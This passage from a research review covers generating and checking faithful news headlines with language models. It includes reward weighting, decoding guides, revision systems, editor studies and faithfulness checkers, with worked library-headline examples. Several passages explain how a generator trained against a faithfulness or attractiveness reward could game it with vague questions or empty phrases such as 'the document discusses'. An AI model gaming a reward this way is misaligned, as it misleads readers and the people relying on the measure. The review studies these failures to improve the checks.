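which gives $\alpha = 0.5/1.05$, or about 0.48. Below that value, the distorted headline's lead in sensationalism outweighs its deficit in faithfulness. If it also scored 0.1 higher for forward references, $\alpha$ would have to exceed 0.57. A faithfulness term therefore makes distortion more expensive without ruling it out, and no single weight is safe for every pair of headlines.

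HonestBait is also trained to imitate the verified headlines, which are mostly accurate. The calculation leaves out this safeguard, but imitation has a weight of only 0.2 in the training objective, compared with 0.8 for the reward.

Raising $\alpha$ isn't a simple fix either. Chen and colleagues give four headlines for a story about formaldehyde in new clothes. At $\alpha = 0$ the headline is a question about how much harm new clothes will do to the body. At 0.4 it is "Rumor has it that formaldehyde in new clothes causes cancer", at 0.8 "Formaldehyde can cause cancer", and at 1 "Formaldehyde is a carcinogen". The researchers consider the second headline both faithful and attractive, and the last two monotonous. The claims also become more certain as $\alpha$ rises, and the last two headlines don't mention clothes. If the article was about whether clothes are dangerous, the headline with the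 most weight on faithfulness omits the question the article answered.

### What the judges preferred

For 100 articles, five native speakers compared HonestBait's headline with another one. They judged which headline made them want to read further, which was more faithful to the article, and which was more fluent, and could declare a tie on each question. The table gives HonestBait's lead in percentage points, which is the share of judgements in its favour minus the share against it.

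| Compared with | Attractiveness | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified headlines written by people | +11.25 | −1.00 | −8.34 |
| Xu and colleagues' sensational generator | +6.00 | +22.33 | +9.25 |
| ProphetNet, a general text generator | +5.60 | +5.50 | −4.33 |
| HonestBait without the faithfulness score | +4.00 | +11.50 | +6.75 |
| HonestBait without the forward-reference score | +16.00 | +5.50 | +6.25 |
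| HonestBait without the sensationalism score | +19.50 | +4.00 | +9.75 |

Judges rated HonestBait's headlines more attractive than the human headlines and almost as faithful. The human headlines were easy to beat on attractiveness, since the project began from the observation that they were bland. HonestBait's 22-point lead in faithfulness over Xu and colleagues' system, which rewarded sensationalism but not entailment, is the larger result. HonestBait was also slightly more attractive than that system, so its greater faithfulness did not make it less appealing.

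The lower half of the table comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time. Removing the faithfulness score reduced faithfulness the most, but removing either of the other two scores also reduced it. We would not expect this if there were a simple trade-off between accuracy and appeal. The paper does not explain the result, and differences of four or five points may be noise.

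The table only compares headlines with each other, and a tie on faithfulness can mean that both are right or that both are wrong, so it doesn't show how many of HonestBait's headlines contained a false statement. Judges may also disagree about whether the article supports a strong word, as with HonestBait's headline calling a cancer blood test a scam. The judges seem to have come from the researchers' own lab, although they had not labelled the data. Several percentages don't correspond to a whole number of votes out of 500, so the judges probably did not all rate every pair.

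Chen and colleagues acknowledge that HonestBait works only in Chinese and needs three trained scorers, and that labels for forward references are hard to obtain in other languages. It "still occasionally produces false information", and they describe it as academic work that is not ready for production. They also warn that someone could use it to make fake news more attractive.

A more basic objection is that the faithfulness score does not penalise forward references that deliberately withhold the news, even though these are clickbait by Mordecki and colleagues' definition.

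### Whether the faithfulness scorer learned support or style

HonestBait trains its faithfulness scorer on verified articles, pairing each with its own headline as an example of entailment and with the corresponding fake headline as an example of contradiction. The fake headline usually makes a different claim, but it is also written differently, so a scorer could do well by recognising the style of fake news without comparing the headline with the article.

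Chen and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in their scorer, which tended to accept a headline because it contained "rumor" or "verification", as many verified headlines do. It also tended to accept headlines that shared many words with the article. That is risky because the inaccurate headline "Council to vote on closing three of nine libraries" shares nearly all its words with an accurate one.

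They countered this by training a second, deliberately crude program alongside the scorer. The crude program is given the words that occur but not their order, so it can learn only shortcuts. The scorer's internal representation is then forced to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the crude program's, which removes what the word list alone could supply. The scorer has to rely on what remains, ideally the relation between the two texts.

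This is a sensible precaution, but the paper doesn't report the scorer's accuracy with and without it. The overall accuracy of 83% on test pairs doesn't show whether the precaution works, because those pairs also set verified headlines against fake ones. It would be more informative to hide the articles and see how far the accuracy falls, or to try headlines whose tone is misleading, such as a sober one with a wrong number and a lurid one that the article supports.

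The ablation is some evidence that the scorer learned more than style, because people who could see the articles judged the headlines less faithful when the scorer was removed. A sober tone could have influenced their judgments too, though 11.5 points is a large difference to attribute to tone. The scorer is also vulnerable to reward hacking, as Xu and colleagues' was.

### Thresholds and altered examples

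A developer can also score faithfulness as pass or fail. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quality*, describe DIVER, a system that writes several headlines at once for advertisements on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Its faithfulness reward is the share of headlines in the set that reach a given score. With a pass mark of 0.7, the accurate library headline would get 1 and the false one 0, a much wider gap than under HonestBait's formula. But a headline that just passes gets the same faithfulness reward as a perfect one, so only the other rewards matter above the pass mark.

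During training, DIVER averages the faithfulness reward with four others, including predicted clicks and variety, instead of discarding unfaithful headlines. A set with a few unfaithful headlines can therefore still score higher than others. The variety reward also counts exaggeration as one of the rhetorical styles a set should cover, along with questions, metaphors and plain statements. Exaggeration may be normal in advertising, but a newsroom would have to remove it from that list.

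The faithfulness reward raised DIVER's score on an automatic entailment measure only slightly, from 75.09 to 76.72. Removing the reward for predicted clicks lowered the score slightly, to 76.20, so rewarding clicks apparently did little harm to entailment in this experiment. DeepSeek V3, a larger general model without DIVER's training, scored 83.83. On the live platform, DIVER raised the click rate by 1.4%, but Wang and colleagues do not report whether readers found the advertisements accurate.

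Headlines tailored to individual readers create a similar conflict, because tailoring pushes the model to stress whatever a reader has clicked on before. Yang, Lian and Ao (2025), in *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation*, address this with contrastive learning, a technique that trains a model to separate good examples from bad ones. Their system also compares the new article with stories the reader has clicked on to decide which key facts to focus on. *CAP-LLM* (2025) adds its own contrastive penalty to a large language model. Both papers report a better balance between personal appeal and factual consistency on the same public collection of news. Unlike a click score, contrastive training can in principle teach a model the difference between "two of nine" and "three of nine", if the bad examples include errors that small.

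### Steering each word

Aperstein and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and influence its choice of words as it writes. They regard clickbait as a matter of degree, so they list ten legitimate headline devices and describe a proportionate and an excessive use of each. For instance, a headline that tells only part of the story can invite interest while still giving the core fact, or it can withhold that fact to force a click. Emphasis can match the importance of an event or inflate it.

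The method adapts FUDGE, which Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, developed for controlling properties such as formality or topic. FUDGE needs only the base model's probabilities for the next word and a small guide model. The guide reads an unfinished text and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the desired property $a$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next word $x_i$, given the words so far and the property, is

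$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:i})\,P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

For each candidate word, the program multiplies the base model's ordinary probability by the guide's estimate once that word has been added. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model has written "Council" and is choosing between two next words, "to" with a probability of 60% and "axes" with 40%. Before the rest of the headline is written, the guide estimates a 90% chance that it will be free of clickbait after "Council to" and a 30% chance after "Council axes". Multiplying each word's probability by the guide's estimate gives 0.54 and 0.12. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these lower the probability of "axes" from 40% to 18%.

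Yang and Klein warn that FUDGE can't guarantee the property, because the guide only estimates it and the program considers only the base model's 200 most likely words. In one test, the models had to write the second line of a couplet with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending. FUDGE succeeded in 44% of cases, a fine-tuned model in 21% and the unguided model in none.

Aperstein and colleagues use two guides, one for clickbait and one for the devices they want to encourage. For the words so far, $x_{1:t}$, and a candidate next word $y$, they calculate

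$$\log p(y\mid x_{1:t}) \propto \log p_{\text{LLM}}(y\mid x_{1:t}) + \lambda_{\text{pos}} S_{\text{pos}} - \lambda_{\text{neg}} S_{\text{cb}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ measures the desired devices in the text including $y$, $S_{\text{cb}}$ is the estimated probability of clickbait, and the two $\lambda$s set the strength of each guide. FUDGE multiplies by a probability, so a word that almost certainly leads to clickbait almost disappears, whereas the program here subtracts a number no larger than 1 from a logarithm. With $\lambda_{\text{neg}} = 1$, the setting in the paper's examples, the clickbait guide can change the odds between two words by a factor of at most 2.7 at each step. In the library example, it would lower "axes" to 27% instead of 18%.

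To train the guides, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite neutral Reuters headlines as clickbait, using up to three of the devices in each. They split every headline into its opening fragments so that the guides could learn to judge unfinished text. But the data contain only neutral headlines and clickbait, with no examples of a device used in moderation, which is what the system is supposed to produce. The guide that encourages curiosity learned from clickbait, so the two guides partly work against each other, and moderation has to come from the balance between them.

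The clickbait guide reached an AUROC above 0.99 on new headlines of the same kind. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random clickbait headline above a random neutral one, so 1 is perfect. Aperstein and colleagues say they expected this from such controlled data. The guide may have learned to recognise only the kind of clickbait GPT-4o-mini writes, so the result is weak evidence that it can detect clickbait written by people.

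### Checking the rewrites against the originals

Aperstein and colleagues conclude that their clickbait control makes headlines more faithful to the source, but they report no faithfulness score and leave human judgements to future work. Their evidence is five rewritten headlines, including the Lockheed Martin one that added a worry about taxpayers. The table compares the other four with the original headlines, which were the system's only input.

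| Original headline | Rewrite with clickbait control | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "European football: Harry Kane breaks personal record, Dortmund suffer loss" | "European Football: Can Harry Kane's Unstoppable Form Breed a New Era of Success?" | One record becomes unstoppable form; the record and Dortmund's loss disappear |
| "Venezuelan crisis spawns boom in gambling" | "Venezuela's Desperate Struggle Highlights Troubled Citizens' Frenzied Quest for Luck" | A boom becomes a frenzy; gambling is only implied |
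| "Arctic drilling hits speed bumps in U.S. tax bill" | "Frozen ambitions stall in Washington's fiscal freeze" | Speed bumps become a stall; drilling disappears |
| "Apple case exposes ongoing government rift over encryption policy" | "Behind Closed Doors: The Apple Case Reveals a Deepening Divide Over Encryption Secrets" | An ongoing rift deepens; closed doors and secrets appear |

All four rewrites strengthen something, and most leave out the main fact. In two of the five cases, the version without clickbait control is closer to the original. One keeps the $450 million in the Lockheed Martin headline, and the other describes a divide over encryption policy without mentioning secrets.

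This is unsurprising given the formula, because neither guide takes the original headline or the article as input. They score only whether the new text resembles clickbait or uses a certain device, so preserving the meaning depends on the base model. The headline "Council to vote on closing three of nine libraries" would fully satisfy the clickbait guide.

A guide that also read the article could look for factual errors. *PrefixNLI* (2025) aims to detect factual inconsistencies in a text as soon as they arise, before the text is complete. It created examples by having a model insert errors into summaries, such as a plausible inference that the document does not state, a wrong date or count, or several facts merged into one inaccurate generalisation. These errors are common in headlines too. Such a detector could lower the probability of "axes" because the council has not voted, whatever the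 word's tone. It would still have trouble when the decisive words come late, since "Council to close libraries" becomes accurate only if it continues with something like "if vote passes".

### Instructions to stay faithful

Asking for accuracy is the simplest safeguard, but it backfired with most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tried it on. Telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall, though the effect varied between models. On medical abstracts, this instruction reduced LLaMA 3.3's excess of generalised conclusions from 69 to 56 per hundred summaries, but raised DeepSeek's from 26 to 48.

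A more specific instruction may work better. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers add a hidden request to report findings in the past tense, though this would sound odd in most headlines. A publisher could instead require the model to keep numbers and phrases such as "may" or "to vote on", but the study did not test that.

### Checking and revising a draft

A program can instead compare a finished headline with its article and rewrite it if necessary. Li and colleagues built such a system, OMGuard, for misleading omissions in news previews, each of which consists of a headline and a picture. It works in four steps:

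1. The model describes what a reader would understand from the preview alone.
2. It describes what a reader would understand from the full article.
3. It decides whether the difference is misleading and explains why.
4. It uses the explanation to rewrite the headline, adding at most three words.

In a test on previews whose headlines were already known to be correctable, OMGuard corrected 95% of them when given a reliable explanation of what was misleading, and 75% when it had to find and explain the problem itself. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model OMGuard was built from, fell from 88% to 27% in the same comparison, so the difficult part was noticing the problem. Before the extra training, that model recognised only 42% of misleading previews.

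When the researchers told a model that a preview was misleading but did not explain why, the success rate dropped to 17%. An editor who tells a model only that its draft is misleading may therefore get little improvement. A comment such as "this leaves out that the council has not voted" identifies what the model needs to fix. In 67% of the misleading cases, the fault was missing background or conditions, which a few words can often restore.

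These results are more encouraging than those for simple instructions, with some reservations. Language models supplied the benchmark's labels, although people who checked them agreed in more than 94% of cases. Some previews mislead through the picture, and rewriting the headline corrected only 46% of those. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a rewrite can introduce a new bias. When OMGuard was told to preserve the original wording as far as possible, it kept much less of it than the reference corrections did. The experiment shows that a model can repair a headline, but it did not measure whether the repaired headline would still make people want to read the story.

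Several models can also check one another. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) corrects news summaries by consensus and tries to avoid excessive rewriting. Three evaluators found the corrected summaries more reliable, but they looked at only 50 examples, and the researchers call this validation preliminary.

### Editors' approval

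Apple and Google published machine-written headlines without an editor checking them first. Newsrooms more often use models as assistants. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, lists headline writing among the main uses of AI in the industry and names the Associated Press, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* as users. Journalists who use the model as a sounding board can reject a bad suggestion if they notice it.

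In an early experiment, described in *Harnessing the Power of LLMs*, Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2023) found that human involvement does not automatically improve headlines. They had 40 people with experience in journalism, editing or writing produce headlines for 20 articles, some with help from GPT-3.5. Another 20 people ranked the headlines from 1 (best) to 6, considering taste, attractiveness, clarity and truth together.

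| How the headline was made | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Published original | 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 3.2 |
| Person chose keywords, then one of three suggestions | 3.4 |
| The same, and could then edit the headline | 3.4 |
| Person chose one of three suggestions | 3.7 |
| Person wrote it without AI | 3.8 |

People who picked from three suggestions did worse than the model alone, and letting people edit did not improve the average result. Ding and colleagues still considered human control necessary because the model's output was good on average but sometimes flawed. A single ranking for four qualities can't show whether editing removed false statements, since a headline may keep the same rank if an editor corrects an error but makes it duller. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. Current models probably make fewer errors, which may make it harder for editors to stay alert for them.

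People can overlook faults in a script even when they have to read it aloud. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) followed five student journalists who used an AI tool to turn articles into short video scripts. An editor attributed 11 of 15 major problems and 15 of 19 minor ones to the tool. The students had accepted the faulty lines and performed them on camera. Most of the problems concerned tone, length or clarity, not false facts, and the most common major problem was a script that sounded too positive, like an advertisement. The students typically answered "I guess it seemed OK" when asked why they had kept awkward phrases. Their work improved with practice and criticism, and some later videos needed no changes.

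A published text may not have been checked thoroughly. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a review of 100 published articles that a detector had classified as AI-generated and 100 that it had classified as human-written. Researchers found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Typical errors were invented quotations, incorrect statistics and wrong dates. An editor can check a headline against its article much faster than they can check the article itself, but this comparison won't catch an invented figure that appears in both.

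## Tests of automatic faithfulness measures

Phones and news feeds generate too many headlines for people to check by hand, so developers need programs to check them all. Researchers have built programs that count the words a headline shares with its article, classify whether the article entails the headline, generate and answer questions about the text, or prompt a large language model to rate faithfulness. Each method has trouble with at least one of the invented library headlines.

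### Word overlap

ROUGE compares a generated headline with one that a person wrote for the same article. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* adjacent words:

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{n-grams of the human headline that the generated one shares}}{\text{all n-grams of the human headline}}$$

Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation*, contrast this with BLEU, which divides by the number of n-grams in the machine-generated text.

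Suppose the human headline is "Council to vote on closing two of nine libraries", which has nine words and eight pairs of adjacent words. The scores below are calculated from exact matches only, ignoring capitalization.

| Generated headline | ROUGE-1 (single words) | ROUGE-2 (pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Council to vote on closing three of nine libraries | 8/9 = 0.89 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Council axes town's libraries | 2/9 = 0.22 | 0 |
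| Fury as libraries face closure | 1/9 = 0.11 | 0 |
| Is this the end for the town's libraries? | 1/9 = 0.11 | 0 |
| What the council plans for your library | 1/9 = 0.11 | 0 |
| Two branches could shut after March decision | 1/9 = 0.11 | 0 |

The headline with the wrong number scores far higher than the rest. The last headline is faithful, but it scores no better than the one with invented public anger.

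Some later measures, such as BERTScore, compare the meanings of words, which they represent as lists of numbers. They would count "shut" in the last headline as a near match for "closing". But "two" and "three" are also close in meaning, so the wrong number would probably still lower the score only slightly. ROUGE also doesn't use the article when it compares a headline with a human one, so it can't show whether the human headline was accurate.

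### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier estimates the probability that an article supports its headline. It learns to do this from pairs of texts that people have labelled. The scores in the next table are illustrative and do not come from a real classifier.

| Headline | Illustrative score | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Council to vote on closing two of nine libraries | 0.97 | The article reports exactly this |
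| Council to vote on closing three of nine libraries | 0.60 | One wrong word among many that match |
| Council axes town's libraries | 0.10 | The council has not decided |
| Fury as libraries face closure | 0.20 | The article mentions no anger |
| Is this the end for the town's libraries? | 0.50 | A question asserts nothing |
| What the council plans for your library | 0.70 | Almost nothing in it could be false |

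A good classifier would score the headline with the wrong number below 0.60, but classifiers can learn to rely on shared words, as HonestBait's scorer did. The last two headlines pose a more basic problem because neither contains a false statement, and people disagree about what the question suggests.

Luo and colleagues also describe a finer version, dependency arc entailment, which tests each grammatical link in a sentence separately. It could show that the link between "council" and "axes" is the unsupported one, but it can't test a link to a fact the headline leaves out.

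### ExHalder, an early detector for headlines

In 2023, Shen and colleagues at Google built ExHalder, an entailment classifier for headlines. They collected 6,270 articles with headlines written by the NHNet model. Three people with journalism degrees judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the label. They labelled 1,934 headlines as hallucinated and 4,336 as supported, and wrote comments on 2,074 pairs.

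The paper's main example is an article titled "Cambridge University moves all lectures online until summer 2021". The generated headline was "Cambridge university to stop online lectures". Four of its six words appear in the article's title, but it means nearly the opposite.

A few thousand examples are not many for such a task. The researchers therefore first trained ExHalder on public entailment data in which people had explained their answers, and then on 5,190 of the headline pairs. The system has three parts:

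1. The reasoning classifier reads the article and headline and writes a verdict followed by a reason. For the Cambridge headline, the reason was "Stop online lectures vs move all lectures online until summer 2021".
2. The hinted classifier reads the article, the headline and that reason, and gives a second verdict.
3. The explainer receives the correct verdict and writes reasons for it. It works only during training, where its reasons give the two classifiers more examples to learn from.

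ExHalder judges a new headline by averaging the probabilities from the two classifiers. The table shows results on 731 headlines held out from training. Precision is the share of flagged headlines that were actually hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated headlines that ExHalder flagged.

| Program | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small language model | 73.5% | 71.4% | 31.4% |
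| T5, with 11 billion parameters | 82.4% | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| ExHalder without explanations | 83.2% | 80.0% | 64.7% |
| ExHalder | 84.5% | 82.6% | 67.2% |

ExHalder had the best accuracy but missed a third of the hallucinated headlines. Its main improvement over T5, the model it was built from, was that it raised fewer false alarms, while its recall was almost the same. *Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection*, a later dataset in five languages, was even harder, partly because programs had to choose among three labels instead of two.

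Some of the errors came from the human labels. One headline said that SpaceX had delayed a launch of Starlink satellites, but the article was about a delay in selling Starlink's shares to the public. The human label was "entail", and ExHalder correctly gave a different label.

ExHalder rejected another headline, "Lockdown at 16 hotspots in Thane till March 31", because it found no support for the date. Shen and colleagues count this as a mistake, since the article says "till March end". But the article also reports that the city had completely reversed its position on the lockdown and was limiting restrictions to particular floors or wings of buildings. The headline therefore looks wrong, and ExHalder may have been correct to reject it, although its reason was bad.

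### Question-answering checks

A question-answering check generates questions from the headline, answers them from the article and compares those answers with the headline's. Luo and colleagues describe FEQA, which works this way.

| Headline | Question | Answer in the headline | Answer in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council to vote on closing three of nine libraries | How many libraries will the council vote on closing? | Three | Two |
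| Council axes town's libraries | What is the council axing? | The town's libraries | Two libraries, or no answer |
| Fury as libraries face closure | What do the libraries face? | Closure | Possible closure |
| What the council plans for your library | Who has plans for your library? | The council | The council |

This method detects the wrong number very well, provided that one of the generated questions covers it. It is less reliable with "axes", because the question itself contains the false verb. A program that selects the best-matching phrase may return "two libraries" and get partial credit, although the council is not axing anything yet. "Fury" also passes unless one of the questions is about people's feelings. "Is this the end for the town's libraries?" contains no answer to compare.

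A related measure, QuestEval, also works in the other direction, generating questions from the article and trying to answer them from the headline. The question "How many libraries may close?" would detect the omission in "What the council plans for your library", which doesn't give the number. But headlines are so short that nearly all of them leave most such questions unanswered. Even the faithful library headline doesn't answer "When is the vote?" The check would need a way to decide which questions a headline ought to answer.

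Shen and colleagues compared ExHalder with Q2, a question-answering check, on six public datasets, without training ExHalder on any headlines. ExHalder averaged 82.9% accuracy, and Q2 averaged 77.2%. Q2 did worst, at 66.5%, on the dataset most like headlines, the one-sentence BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge receives the article, the headline and written instructions, and returns a verdict or a score. Unlike the other measures, it can follow instructions to look beyond what the headline asserts. OMGuard, for instance, compares what a reader would understand from the preview alone with what the full article conveys. A judge that did the same with "Is this the end for the town's libraries?" might find that seven are safe and call the headline misleading. The same comparison could catch a headline that withholds a fact. A judge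 instructed only to check whether the article contradicts the headline might pass both headlines.

Results also depend heavily on the model used as the judge. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), two models checked the same 1,000 summaries for hallucinations. GPT-5.2 flagged none of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 25.5%. Human reviewers examined cases where the two disagreed and found that GPT-5.2 gave overly high faithfulness scores, even to summaries with small factual errors.

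*Real-World Summarization* (2025) found the same kind of bias in short highlights written from hotel descriptions and reviews, which resemble headlines in length. Some models used as judges marked too many errors and others too few. The best measure had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect. A judge can also give different verdicts on the same text. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each judge three times on the same texts and took the majority verdict, but agreement with people still varied greatly between datasets. Newer and larger models generally did better.

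### How well current checkers agree with people

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. Researchers score checkers by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

In November 2026 the highest scores were 79.51%, which Hobbs and Hinson (2026) reached in *GauntletScore* by combining three models, and 79.45%, from a specialised checker with 27 billion parameters. On a sample of about 3,000 claims, a general frontier model alone scored 79.6% and the combination scored 80.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they published its verdict on every claim, so others can check the score.

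Models with similar scores can make different errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a specialised model that returns a probability instead of text, on 495 claims from the same collection. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8%, and letting it reason for longer barely changed its score. Jev scored 73.3% at less than a hundredth of the cost, but it approved 23% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra. A publisher that mainly wants to stop false headlines should therefore look at how often each model approves unsupported claims.

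Models and experts also agree moderately when they give scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two open models with experts who had rated 320 summaries for factual consistency. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.64 for one model and 0.53 for the other. The experts agreed with each other more closely than either model agreed with them.

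Older results were much worse on hard cases. *FaithBench* (2024) collected article summaries on which detectors often disagreed, and every detector it tested scored close to 50%, including GPT-4o at 56%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported 84% on the same collection for a judge based on o3-mini-high, a reasoning model. The judge also received human-labelled examples of hallucinations, so the gain is not all due to the better model.

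The human labels in these tests are imperfect too. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five language models flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful. In one of their four datasets, this was true of 40% of the summaries labelled faithful. An annotator checked a sample of 28 disputed sentences from that dataset and found 22 of them unfaithful. People apparently tend to label a summary faithful if it is mostly right.

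A headline is too short for a bad sentence to go unnoticed among good ones, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for smaller claims within sentences. "Council to vote on closing three of nine libraries" gets most of its smaller claims right, but not all. A checker that rejects it could be marked wrong if a careless annotator had labeled it faithful.

### Rare errors and false alarms

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if distorted headlines are rare. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 headlines are distorted, and that a detector flags 90% of the distorted ones (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the faithful ones (its specificity). It would flag 180 distorted headlines and 980 faithful ones.

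| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Faithful | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 alarms are right, or 15.5%. In general, for a share $p$ of distorted headlines, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$,

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

If 10% of the headlines were distorted, half of the same detector's flags would be correct. If a third of the headlines were distorted, 82% of its flags would be correct. If only 2% were distorted, its specificity would have to exceed 98% for most of its flags to be correct.

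About a third of ExHalder's test headlines were hallucinated, although Shen and colleagues describe such errors as infrequent in practice. Its accuracy, precision and recall together imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the faithful headlines. If only 2% of headlines were hallucinated, its precision would fall from 83% to about 16%.

Current checkers have the same problem. The next table uses Hobbs and Hinson's results on one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, the part of LLM-AggreFact most like headlines. Readers A and B are two of the three models that GauntletScore combines. The last column applies the formula to their rates, assuming that 2% of headlines are distorted.

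| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Alarms that would be right at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 64.9% | 85.0% | 5% |
| Reader A | 76.5% | 75.1% | 6% |
| Reader B | 84.9% | 62.3% | 8% |

These rates may not carry over to headlines from current models, but they show that the checker that catches the most errors can also raise the highest share of false alarms. Simple rules can raise false alarms too. GauntletScore's rule for comparing numbers wrongly rejected 107 supported claims across the whole test and caught 29 unsupported ones. A headline saying that seven libraries would stay open could fail such a rule, because the article gives only the numbers nine and two.

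A detector with many false alarms may still be useful. In the first example, an editor could read 1,160 headlines instead of 10,000 and find 180 of the 200 distorted ones. An automatic system could discard every flagged headline and generate another, which takes little computation. Among the headlines that passed, the share of distorted ones would fall from 2% to about 0.2%. False alarms do harm when people stop reading the alarms because most are wrong, or when the detector regularly rejects the clearest headlines.

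False alarms also distort published error rates. The detector in the example flags 11.6% of headlines when only 2% are distorted. Hobbs and Hinson cite the company Vectara's October 2026 finding that the newest models from four leading developers hallucinated in 6.5% to 19.2% of summaries. Vectara measures these rates with an automatic detector, so the true rates could be lower if it raises many false alarms, or higher if it misses many errors.

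### Tests on headlines and sensational wording

Most of these tests used ordinary summaries or answers to questions, but *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested judges on sensational headlines. Zhou and Zhang wrote five Chinese headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events, including a neutral one, an emotional one with an approximate number, and a positive one. Four Chinese language models rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, on scales of 1 to 5.

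Compared with the neutral version, the emotional version raised severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and the positive version lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. This is partly reasonable, since a judge given only a headline has to rely on its wording. Giving the judges the article as well reduced the shift by 54% to 80%, but some remained in every model. A checker should therefore always receive the article, though a word like "fury" may still lead it to overrate an event's severity.

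The models also rated headlines with a negative verb as more misleading, by 0.33 to 1.06 points. They may be right, since a stronger verb can mislead. Twenty people who rated the real events gave a similar difference of 0.76 points. Zhou and Zhang do not report how the article changed these ratings, or whether the judges could distinguish lurid words that the article supports from those it does not.

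In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained small models, called OmniScore, to rate headlines and other text from 1 to 5 for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. GPT-4.1 labelled the training and development data, which included about 36,000 headlines.

The headline prompt given to GPT-4.1 contradicts itself. It includes the article's text, but it also contains the line "No supporting source/context is provided" and an instruction to judge faithfulness from general knowledge. The cause seems to be a careless find-and-replace in the question-answering prompt. For example, it turned "does not answer the query" into "does not candidate_headline the query" and "questionable" into "article_textable".

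A judge that followed these instructions would measure something closer to factuality than faithfulness. It would have no basis for rejecting "Council to vote on closing three of nine libraries", because general knowledge can't show whether the number is two or three. GPT-4.1 may have used the article anyway, so it is unclear how much the mistake affected the results.

The people who rated the 2,000 test headlines did have the articles, and their guidelines told them to lower the faithfulness score for unsupported information. The best small model's ratings differed from theirs by an average of 0.60 points across the four qualities, compared with 0.89 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. That is a good result for such small models, but it is weak evidence that they can find distortions. The raters gave the headlines an average faithfulness score of 4.43 out of 5, so a model could do well by rating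 almost everything highly.

*What Makes You CLIC* (Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well programs recognise clickbait in Croatian headlines from a 20-year period, nearly half of which contained it. A model trained for the task did better than general language models. However, a program can recognise clickbait without knowing whether the article supports the headline.

### Training a generator against a measure

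A faithfulness measure can also serve as a reward during training, as in HonestBait. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) used an entailment classifier this way, and the resulting summaries were more consistent with their sources in both human and automatic evaluations. But the researchers warned that training can't reduce errors the classifier doesn't detect.

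It can even make such errors more common if the generator also gets a reward for attracting readers. The next table adds an illustrative attractiveness score to the earlier illustrative entailment scores.

| Headline | Attractiveness | Entailment | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council to vote on closing two of nine libraries | 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.27 |
| Council axes town's libraries | 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
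| Is this the end for the town's libraries? | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| What the council plans for your library | 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.50 |

With the entailment score, the false headline now gets the lowest reward, as intended, but the least informative headline gets the highest. A generator trained on this reward would learn to write hints and questions instead of statements.

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that adding phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to existing summaries raised their scores on several measures without making them more accurate. A generator rewarded by such a measure could learn to add similar phrases.

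Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, try to make this harder by combining several weak measures. Their method generates pairs of summaries with very similar wording and uses the measures to choose the better one in each pair. It drops pairs on which the measures strongly disagree and trains the model on the rest. The similar wording lets the model learn from small differences, such as "two" instead of "three".

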